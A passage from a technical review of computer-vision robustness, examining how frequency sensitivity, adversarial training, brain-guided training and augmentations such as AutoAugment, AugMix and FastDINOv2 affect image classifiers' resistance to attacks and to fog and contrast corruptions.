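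The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, and noise between about 28 and 56 cycles per image did the most harm. People therefore tolerated noise at both low and high frequencies. Network channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's channel covered a 63-fold range of frequencies, almost the full range tested.

Subramanian and colleagues also compared ResNet-50s that differed only in their ℓ2 training budget. Larger budgets gave wider channels, so by this measure adversarial training spreads sensitivity over more bands. Among these networks, the channel's width, centre and peak noise sensitivity together explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack. With ten networks at most, three unrelated properties would explain about a third of the variation by chance. They propose narrowing the channel to make networks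 more robust, although the adversarially trained networks with wider channels were more robust, and they leave open whether channel width causally affects robustness.

A model can have a wide channel and still rely heavily on low frequencies, because masking and filtering measure different things. Filtering removes information, so it does little harm if another band carries the same information. Masking leaves the information in place but adds a misleading signal, which can outweigh the evidence from every other band. The added noise can also be much stronger than a photograph's own high-frequency content, whereas a filter can remove only what is there. Conversely, noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks tolerate high-frequency noise but can still depend on fine detail. Subramanian and colleagues note that the two methods also give different results in people.

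The 50% threshold may explain some of the widening. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images, and the test used only those. If a network scores 55% without noise, a little noise in any band is enough to push it below 50%, so its channel looks wide even if it isn't especially sensitive to noise. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, corrected for this by dividing each network's accuracy by its accuracy on the low-contrast images without noise. They also used the whole ImageNet validation set and all thousand classes.

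With these changes, the adversarially trained networks had some of the narrowest channels, and narrower channels were associated with greater robustness to attacks. One sentence in the paper's summary of the result states the opposite relation, so the direction remains somewhat uncertain. The centre of the channel was not significantly related to robustness. The claim that adversarial training widens the channel therefore depends on how one corrects for accuracy on low-contrast images.

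Gavrikov and Keuper also measured the preference for low frequencies, as accuracy on low-pass images divided by clean accuracy. They compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training, so architecture cannot explain the differences between them. Networks with a stronger low-frequency preference tended to be more robust to attacks, but across all 48 the preference had no meaningful relation to accuracy on clean images, corruptions or drawings. Among the adversarially trained networks, robustness first rose with the preference and then fell. If relying on low frequencies were the main cause of robustness, robustness should not have fallen as the preference grew. But training with excessive perturbation budgets may have damaged these networks in other ways, and the study did not vary the preference and the budget separately.

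### Networks guided by the human visual cortex

Adversarial training makes networks slightly more like the visual cortex of monkeys. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, showed networks small striped patches, recorded which frequency each unit responded to most strongly, and scored how closely the distribution of these frequencies matched that of cells in macaque V1. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.763 to 0.817 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 for a ResNet-18. The second increase is about half the standard deviation across repeated measurements. Many units in the robust networks still responded most strongly to the highest frequency tested, so a network can become more robust without losing its high-frequency units.

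Training networks on brain data can also make them robust without training them on attacks. In *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 to predict both an image's label and the response of a region of the human visual cortex to that image. They trained a separate network for each of seven regions along the ventral visual stream, the pathway the brain uses to recognise objects. Networks trained with later regions were harder to attack than those trained with earlier ones. Training with random signals, or with responses to the wrong images, did not produce these gains.

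Shao, Ren and colleagues used these networks to test the frequency explanation. They attacked the seven guided networks and three controls with PGD, divided the energy of the successful perturbations into octaves, and compared each octave's share with the network's robustness. They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget, for budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

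| Frequencies (cycles per image) | Rank correlation between share of energy and robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

The correlation of 0.98 means that ranking the ten networks by energy in the human channel gave almost the same order as ranking them by robustness. It does not establish that using the same frequencies as people makes a network robust. The shares must add up to 100%, so a network with less energy at 56–112 cycles must have more in other bands, and the four correlations are not independent findings. The result for 7–14 cycles is also the weakest statistically, with a p-value of 0.033 in an analysis that tested six bands.

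The researchers next tried to create these preferences directly. They trained new ResNet-18s on 50 ImageNet classes, replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that were phase-scrambled in all but one frequency band. Phase scrambling keeps the strength of each wave but moves it to a random position, which destroys any shapes the waves form. The intact band was therefore the only reliable source of information in those images. The researchers also tried filtering out the other bands, but this shifted the perturbation spectra less precisely and did not improve robustness. Filtering gives a network less reason to ignore those bands on ordinary images.

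One condition left only the human channel intact, and another left only the waves below 3.5 cycles. Two more used masks with the same frequency response as Gaussian blurs from earlier work, including the 1.5-pixel blur of Li and colleagues. On an image 224 pixels wide, that blur keeps half the strength of a wave with 28 cycles, so it partly preserves the human channel. If blurred training helped because it preserved the human channel, leaving that channel fully intact should have helped more.

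Guiding networks towards the human channel made them easier to attack, and replacing more of the training images made them easier still. The training had taken effect, since the perturbation spectra moved towards the human channel as intended. Leaving low frequencies intact made networks as robust as ordinary training did, or slightly more so. Training on a mixture of images that preserved either the human channel or the lowest frequencies produced a spectrum fairly close to that of the guided networks, but made networks less robust than ordinary training did.

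The robustness gains from favouring low frequencies were also small for the size of the shift. When training was matched to that of the guided networks, preserving only waves below 3.5 cycles shifted the spectrum about twice as far as brain guidance had, but the network was no more robust than any guided one. A mixture of blur masks shifted the spectrum up to four times as far, but the network was only as robust as one guided by the lateral occipital region, whose spectrum had hardly moved towards low frequencies. If low-frequency preference were the main reason brain guidance works, the larger shifts should have given larger gains.

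A perturbation spectrum can shift towards a band either because the model relies more on that band or because it relies less on others. These changes can have opposite effects on robustness, which may explain why the correlations and the interventions disagree. Suppose a linear classifier has a weight of 4 on a middle band and 8 on a high band. The best ℓ2 attack is proportional to the weights, so it puts 20% of its energy in the middle band, and an attack of norm 1 lowers the score by about 8.9. Halving the high-band weight raises the middle band's share to 50% and reduces the drop to 5.7. Doubling the middle-band weight instead also raises the share to 50%, but increases the drop to 11.3. If the score on clean images stays the same, the first change makes the classifier more robust and the second makes it less robust.

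Brain guidance may have worked mainly by lowering sensitivity outside the favoured bands, and phase scrambling by raising it within them. We can't tell from the spectra, because they show only each band's share. If so, the experiments show that making a network more sensitive to a band isn't enough to make it robust, but making it less sensitive to the other bands could still help. Adversarial training lowers sensitivity directly, but the study included no adversarially trained networks.

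Shao, Ren and colleagues also tested whether a network depends on each band by scrambling that band alone. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the waves below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. But the lower band is wider in octaves. If power falls exactly as 1/k², the lower band holds about a quarter of an image's energy, excluding average brightness, while the human channel holds about 15%. Robustness may have dropped further partly because scrambling the lower band disrupts more of the image.

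They suggest that brain guidance works by changing how a network organises its responses to images, and that the frequency shift is a by-product. In earlier work, guided networks' responses formed more compact groups by class, and these groups were easier to separate. Consistent with this, training on phase-scrambled images did little to make the similarities between a network's responses to different images more like those in the brain. This doesn't yet establish the explanation, which would require changing how the responses are organised while holding frequency preference fixed.

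### Adding a frequency bias to adversarial training

A low-frequency bias might still help a network that also trains on attacks. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, tested this by inserting a small module after the main stages of a convolutional network. The module splits the network's internal feature maps x into a low-pass part x̂ and the remainder, then recombines them with a weight α:

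output = α x̂ + (1 − α)(x − x̂)

By default, the network learns a value of α between 0.5 and 1 for each channel, so it can favour low frequencies but not high ones. Filtering the feature maps avoids discarding fine detail from the image. It also makes the module a less direct test of the frequency account, because a feature map can vary smoothly even when it represents fine detail. For example, a unit that detects fur may respond evenly across a whole animal.

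The module improved robustness in nearly every comparison, though usually only slightly. Against AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of a wide residual network from 51.4% to 51.9% with PGD training and from 52.3% to 52.9% with TRADES. The gains with a ResNet-18 were 1.8 and 0.4 points, but clean accuracy fell by more than 2 points in each case. The largest gain was 2.8 points, on CIFAR-100.

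An experiment with fixed weights suggests that much of the gain was unrelated to frequency. When α is 0.5, the formula gives x/2 whatever the filter does, so the module halves the low and high frequencies of every feature alike. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES without the module | 84.4% | 52.5% |
| α = 0.1 (favours high frequencies) | 80.0% | 53.2% |
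| α = 0.5 (favours neither) | 81.9% | 53.9% |
| α = 1 (low frequencies only) | 82.3% | 54.2% |
| Learned α | 81.9% | 54.8% |

Bu and colleagues do not state which form of adversarial training they used for the fixed-weight versions, but the result for learned weights matches that of their TRADES network. If they used TRADES, even the version that favoured high frequencies beat the network without the module. Using low frequencies alone added only about 0.3 points over having no preference, while learned weights added 0.8, some of which could come from adjusting each channel separately.

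The cutoff of the low-pass filter had a clearer effect. Lowering it to a quarter of its starting value raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 50.1%, but reduced clean accuracy from 82.6% to 80.3%. One would expect this trade-off if fine patterns in the feature maps are useful but vulnerable. The module also increased tolerance of high-frequency noise beyond the level reached by adversarial training, but neither improved tolerance of very low-frequency noise much.

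### Removing faint patterns instead of fine ones

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, found that blur was not the most useful way to restrict what a network sees during training. Their training imitated the development of human sight from birth to age 25. Early images were blurred, short of colour and missing their faintest patterns, and all three limits eased as training went on. At test time the network saw ordinary, sharp images, so no filter protected it from the attacker.

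Under the strongest PGD attack in the main comparison, this training raised accuracy from an ordinary network's 11% to 39%. That attack is fairly weak, since PGD with the usual budget reduces the accuracy of most ordinary networks to almost zero. The result therefore doesn't show that the method can replace adversarial training against strong attacks, but the gain is larger than one would expect from blur alone under the frequency account.

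When Lu and colleagues applied the three limits separately, the limit on faint patterns contributed most to robustness against attacks. It deletes every wave whose power is below a set fraction of that of the image's strongest wave, with the fraction fixed for a given stage of training. Most of the deleted waves are fine ones, because photographs have little power at high frequencies. But the limit also deletes faint coarse patterns and keeps strong fine ones, whereas blur weakens all fine patterns, however strong.

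This fits the linear account of adversarial training, in which the strength of a pattern matters more than its frequency. The comparison isn't decisive, though. Human sensitivity to faint patterns matures more slowly than sharpness of vision, so the network spent longer without faint patterns than with blurred images. A fairer test would apply both limits for the same length of time and remove the same amount of energy from each image.

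## Training for robustness to low-frequency changes

Several training methods make networks more accurate on fog and low contrast, often without lowering accuracy on clean images. Most of them change contrast in a similar way to fog, or mix many kinds of change. The most obvious approach, training on random noise with the same spectrum as fog, lowers accuracy on fog. None of the methods that work has been shown to make a network withstand ℓ∞ attacks as well as adversarial training does.

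### Noise with the spectrum of fog

Yin and colleagues measured how much fog changes CIFAR-10 images at each frequency, on average. They then generated "fog noise" as a sum of waves,

Σ g_ij U_ij

where U_ij is a single wave of norm one, as in the heat maps, and g_ij is a random number with mean zero. The standard deviation of g_ij matches the typical size of fog's change at that frequency. If a network's robustness to a corruption depended only on the corruption's spectrum, training on this noise should help with fog.

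The training did make the network more robust to single low-frequency waves. But accuracy on real fog fell at every level of severity.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The gap grows from 5 points to 28, so a loss of clean accuracy can't explain most of it. The network averaged 75.5% over the five levels, not much better than the 71.9% for the network trained with Gaussian augmentation.

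Fog noise lacks the structure of real fog. The benchmark adds a smooth cloud f to the image x and then scales the result down:

C(x) = a(x + f), with a less than 1

The change is therefore af − (1 − a)x, which combines a cloud with a faint negative of the image. Fog noise has the same average energy at each frequency as this change, but its waves are positioned at random, independently of the image, and it leaves the image at full strength. A network trained on fog noise learns to tolerate coarse random patterns but is not trained to recognise faded objects. If training on noise also makes the network ignore faint patterns, the network would do even worse on faded objects.

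The lost contrast is probably a more important difference than the cloud's structure. The cloud's waves combine into particular shapes, and the cloud can only brighten the image before the scaling, but random coarse waves also look rather like clouds. Training one network on the cloud alone and another on the scaling alone would test whether the contrast matters more.

Yin and colleagues offer a different explanation. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones. Accuracy falls much faster when they remove low frequencies from ImageNet pictures than when they remove high ones. On this view, low-frequency noise damages information that the network can't replace.

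The asymmetry is much weaker on CIFAR-10, the dataset used in the fog-noise experiment. Maiya and colleagues found that deleting most of the lowest frequencies during training did far less harm there than on ImageNet. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the 21 lowest of the 1,024 DCT coefficients in each colour channel from both the training and the test images, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.6 points. Those coefficients cover patterns of up to two and a half cycles across the image, where fog has much of its energy. CIFAR-10 networks can evidently do without the lowest frequencies, although they may not learn to ignore them when the training images contain them.

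### Training against low-frequency attacks

Maiya and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result. They trained networks on adversarial perturbations restricted to a chosen part of the spectrum, using their modified version of PGD. In one experiment they divided the spectrum into four bands and trained one network against each band. In another they trained 64 networks per dataset, each against a single DCT frequency, and attacked every network at every frequency.

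On all three datasets, networks resisted attacks at the frequencies used in their training, including low ones. Training at middle or high frequencies also protected against attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while low-frequency training protected against a narrower range.

Maiya and colleagues say this result contradicts Yin and colleagues, whom they read as claiming that low-frequency training gives no robustness at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues' claim was narrower. Their network trained on fog noise became more robust to low-frequency waves, just as Maiya and colleagues' network became more robust to low-frequency attacks. But it became worse on fog, which Maiya and colleagues did not test.

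The most severe fog on CIFAR-10 is also about six times as large as any perturbation within 8/255. Fog fades the whole picture, whereas an attack adds a pattern to an image that otherwise keeps its contrast. A network could therefore withstand every low-frequency perturbation within the budget and still fail on fog.

The same paper tests how the balance between low and high frequencies affects ordinary ℓ∞ robustness. Each step of the training attack combines two parts:

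step = λ · α · sign(∇_low L) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(∇_high L)

Here ∇_low L is the part of the gradient in the lower 32 of the 64 DCT frequencies, ∇_high L is the part in the upper 32, and α is the step size. Raising λ from 0 to 1 moves the training perturbations from high frequencies to low ones. Maiya and colleagues trained ten networks with different values of λ and found a different pattern on each dataset:

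| Dataset | Clean accuracy as λ rises | Accuracy under attack as λ rises |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | Falls | Rises |
| ImageNet | Falls | Rises, then drops steeply at λ = 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | No clear trend described | Rises at first, then drops steeply |

They attribute the late drop on ImageNet to neglect of the middle frequencies, some of which are in the upper half. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency perturbations matter more for robustness, so training without them fails sooner.

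A related experiment gave the four bands unequal budgets, from ε for the most favoured band down to ε/4 for the least. Favouring low frequencies gave results close to those of standard adversarial training. Favouring high frequencies gave better clean accuracy on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10.

These results support the asymmetry hypothesis on the two larger datasets, where making a network insensitive to coarse patterns lowers its clean accuracy. They also give a developer some control over this loss. But they don't provide a way to restore accuracy on fog, because the networks that lost the most clean accuracy became more robust only to small added patterns.

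### Varied augmentation

AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations chosen to maximise accuracy on clean images, does much better on fog. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, because the benchmark includes both changes, and trained a CIFAR-10 network with the rest. The network averaged 86% accuracy on the common corruptions. Its mean corruption error was 64, compared with 100 for the ordinary network, 98 for Gaussian augmentation and 108 for adversarial training.

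They also trained networks on the corruptions themselves. For each corruption, they trained a network on the twelve others that they could apply during training, at the same severity, and tested it on the one left out. The results in the last column of this table therefore come from a different set of networks for each corruption.

| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary | AutoAugment | Trained on the other corruptions |
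|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 78.3% | 93.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 88.4% | 94.5% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 70.7% | 93.7% |

Training with AutoAugment nearly halved the errors on fog and cut those on contrast by almost three-quarters. The resulting network was less accurate than the ordinary one only on pixelated images. On ImageNet, AutoAugment raised accuracy from 57.2% to 65.3% on fog, from 44.5% to 56.6% on contrast, and by a percentage point on clean images.

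The contrast result is a weaker test on unseen changes than it appears. AutoAugment's remaining operations include histogram equalisation, which spreads out an image's brightness values and so changes its contrast. The network was therefore still trained on images with altered contrast. This could also explain much of the gain on fog, since fog reduces contrast.

AutoAugment protects less well against noise than Gaussian augmentation does, scoring 78.3% on shot noise compared with 92.3%. The ImageNet results for Gaussian noise show a similar gap. Yin and colleagues note that AutoAugment does worse than the ordinary network at some frequencies on the heat map, and they expect benchmarks to need revision as new methods introduce new weaknesses.

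Training on the other corruptions gave large gains on noise and blur, where the training set included corruptions similar to the missing one. Fog gained only 0.6 points, although the training images included both brightness and contrast changes. The noise in the mixture may have hurt performance on fog, and the contrast changes may have made up for it. Even so, this network avoided the 18-point loss on fog caused by training on Gaussian noise alone, so a network can learn to tolerate noise without becoming worse on fog.

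### Contrast changes and pairs of specialists

Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, tested the effect of contrast changes alone. They took a network trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly transformed copies of each image with the original, and fine-tuned it on images with altered contrast. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy improved on fog, frost and brightness, and the error rate on clean images stayed at 11.8%. Accuracy also rose on some kinds of noise but fell on blur.

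They present this as evidence against the conclusion that Yin and colleagues drew from fog noise. It shows that training on one low-frequency change can help with another. But a contrast change multiplies the image, as fog partly does, whereas fog noise only adds to it. Both results are expected if a shared effect on the image matters more than a shared spectrum.

Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise and blur instead reduced the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 32.5%, but raised the clean error to 13.2%. Saikia and colleagues therefore built a pair of specialists and averaged their predictions. One learned from contrast changes and the other from noise and blur. They also trained the second with a penalty on rapid variation in the output of its first layer. For a feature map x, the penalty is the total variation

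Σ |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|

which is large when neighbouring values differ a lot. It discourages the layer from passing on noise, but on its own it raised errors on clean images and on low-frequency corruptions.

A pair of networks usually performs better than a single one, so it is fairest to compare a pair with other pairs. All the networks in this table were trained with AugMix.

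| Pair of networks | Clean error | Average error on corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix only, both networks | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Noise, blur and contrast, both networks | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| Noise and blur in one, contrast in the other | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| The same specialists, with the smoothness penalty | 11.7% | 25.9% |

Dividing the training changes between two specialist networks reduced the corruption error by only 0.6 points compared with giving both networks all of them. Most of the improvement came from adding noise, blur and contrast changes to the training, and much of the rest came from the penalty. Separate high-frequency and low-frequency specialists therefore matter less to the result than the paper's framing suggests.

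The method also helped on photographs of real fog, which few of these studies test. After fine-tuning on clear driving scenes, an ordinary network misclassified 26.3% of objects in foggy traffic pictures. A pair trained with AugMix and a second augmentation method misclassified 19.0%, and the pair of specialists misclassified 17.7%. When the networks also had to locate the objects, the specialists did slightly worse in fog than the other pair, with an average precision of 24.9 against 25.4. The foggy pictures come from a collection of only 1,000 photographs covering four kinds of weather, so these small differences are uncertain.

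### Adding waves to the mixture

Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added single waves with norms of up to 2 to AugMix's list of transformations. They drew frequencies so that coarse and fine waves appeared equally often, because choosing uniformly among all the waves would have favoured fine ones.

| CIFAR-10 test | Ordinary | AugMix | AugMix with waves |
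|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 5.7% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Average error on corruptions | 27.0% | 10.9% | 9.9% |
| Average error over all waves of norm 4 | 68% | 53% | 19% |
| Error for the worst wave of norm 4 | 90% | 90% | 44% |

The resulting network was robust to waves of all frequencies, even at twice the largest norm used in training. It avoided the trade-off in Yin and colleagues' heat maps, where robustness improved at high frequencies but worsened at the lowest ones.

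The benefit for common corruptions was much smaller, with average error falling by one point. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-100, adding waves to AugMix improved accuracy by more than 10 points on several kinds of noise and digital distortion, but lowered it on impulse noise and reduced contrast. A network can therefore become more robust to waves at every frequency and still get worse at recognising low-contrast images. Soklaski and colleagues ask whether robustness to waves in a frequency band reliably predicts robustness to corruptions in that band, and in the earlier fog-noise experiment it did not.

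### Changing what the network sees first

*FastDINOv2*, from July 2025, modifies DINOv2, a method for training vision transformers without labels, by changing the order of the training images instead of their mixture. The first three-quarters of training uses images reduced to half their width and height, which removes fine detail. The rest uses full-size images with Gaussian noise in one random square patch.

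On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the reduced images alone raised accuracy from 51.5% to 55.2% on contrast and from 47.1% to 48.2% on fog, but lowered it by about 2.5 points on Gaussian noise. Yin and colleagues saw the opposite pattern when they put a permanent low-pass filter in front of a network. The results probably differ because the transformer later trained on fine detail. The paper concludes that starting with coarse images leaves the network biased towards high frequencies, because the final stage teaches it to use them.

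Adding the noise patches raised accuracy by 21 to 28 points on the four kinds of noise. Accuracy ended 4.6 points above standard DINOv2 on contrast and 0.8 points above it on fog, while clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Because most of each image stayed clean, the network could learn to tolerate noise while still training on ordinary image content. In Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, leaving half of each batch clean similarly reduced the loss of fog accuracy.

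These results don't match the heat maps for *FastDINOv2* well. The maps show a large fall in error near the centre, but the gain on fog was less than a point. They also show error rising at middle-to-high frequencies, although the gains on noise were large. The advantage on corruptions disappeared with a larger transformer and the whole of ImageNet. Average error was then 56.7%, against 56.5% for standard DINOv2, though training took about 40% less time.

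### Removing the lowest frequencies

Networks can be extremely vulnerable to fog even if they were never trained on noise or attacks. In a June 2026 study, Şirin and colleagues trained ordinary networks to classify pictures by texture, including tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. The mildest of five fog levels lowered these networks' accuracy by as much as 70% but barely affected CIFAR-10 networks. The 70% seems to be in percentage points, since the paper describes the gap between accuracies of 0.90 and 0.88 as 2%.

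They argue that the cause is a low-frequency shortcut, in which a network learns to classify mainly from a few very coarse components, such as shading and camera effects, even though finer detail predicts the label better. To test this, they removed the lowest DCT frequencies from both the training and test images, one diagonal of the frequency chart at a time. Accuracy rose by up to 40 points under fog and by up to 10 points on clean images.

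On the ground pictures, most of the gain on clean images came from removing only the first component, the average brightness of each colour channel. This raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy across six training settings from 69.0% to 76.0%, and removing up to seven more diagonals never raised it above 76.8%. Much of the shortcut in this task is therefore average colour, which fog changes directly. The ImageNet high-pass filter of Yin and colleagues, which raised accuracy on fog by 7 points, also removed average brightness.

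The method only partly restored accuracy under fog, which stayed well below accuracy on clean images. Fog also changes fine detail, although this doesn't show up on linear charts of its spectrum, and a network that relies more on fine detail is more vulnerable to that part of the change. Under blur, removing low frequencies sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The method can also reduce accuracy on clean images. Two vision transformers became less accurate at classifying fabrics, and CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions, became much less accurate on the ground pictures.

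### Keeping ℓ∞ robustness

Most of these methods start from ordinary training, and their evaluations don't include ℓ∞ attacks. A network that does well on fog after AutoAugment or contrast fine-tuning may be as easy to attack as any other. Removing low frequencies probably makes a network easier to attack on small images, because it makes the network rely more on the fine detail that adversarial training teaches it to avoid.

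Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, instead modify an adversarially trained wide residual network. They use wavelets, which are short, localised waves, to split the feature maps near the end of the network into one coarse and three fine parts, then average the four parts. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, the modified network scored 87.3% on clean images and 54.8% under PGD, compared with 87.3% and 54.5% for a well-tuned adversarially trained network without the change. The paper's heat maps show that the modified network made fewer errors than the unmodified one at both low and high frequencies.

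This combination looks promising, but Yan and colleagues report no accuracy on fog or contrast, and better heat maps have been a poor predictor of accuracy on either. The frequency explanation for the method is also doubtful. Their default wavelet, the Haar wavelet, is the simplest one. It splits each two-by-two block into four parts that add up to exactly twice one of the block's four values. Averaging the parts therefore gives half of that value and discards the other three, so it doesn't smooth the feature map or favour its low frequencies.

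On fog, the adversarial training method in *Stylized Adversarial Defense* came closer to the accuracy of ordinary training, but its network was still about 5 points less accurate. None of these papers reports a network that matches both standard adversarial training under ℓ∞ attack and ordinary training on fog.

Averaging the predictions of two specialized networks, as Saikia and colleagues do, would not solve the problem. Suppose one network is adversarially trained and the other is accurate on fog but has no protection against attacks. An attacker can usually make the unprotected network assign almost all its probability to a wrong class. That class's average probability is then nearly one half or more, and the correct class can match it only if the protected network is almost certain of the right answer.

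Training one network on both ℓ∞ attacks and contrast changes would avoid this weakness. Experiments by Dai and colleagues suggest that such a mixture could work, but with a tradeoff. Adding warping attacks to ℓ2 training greatly improved robustness to warping but reduced robustness to ℓ2 attacks.
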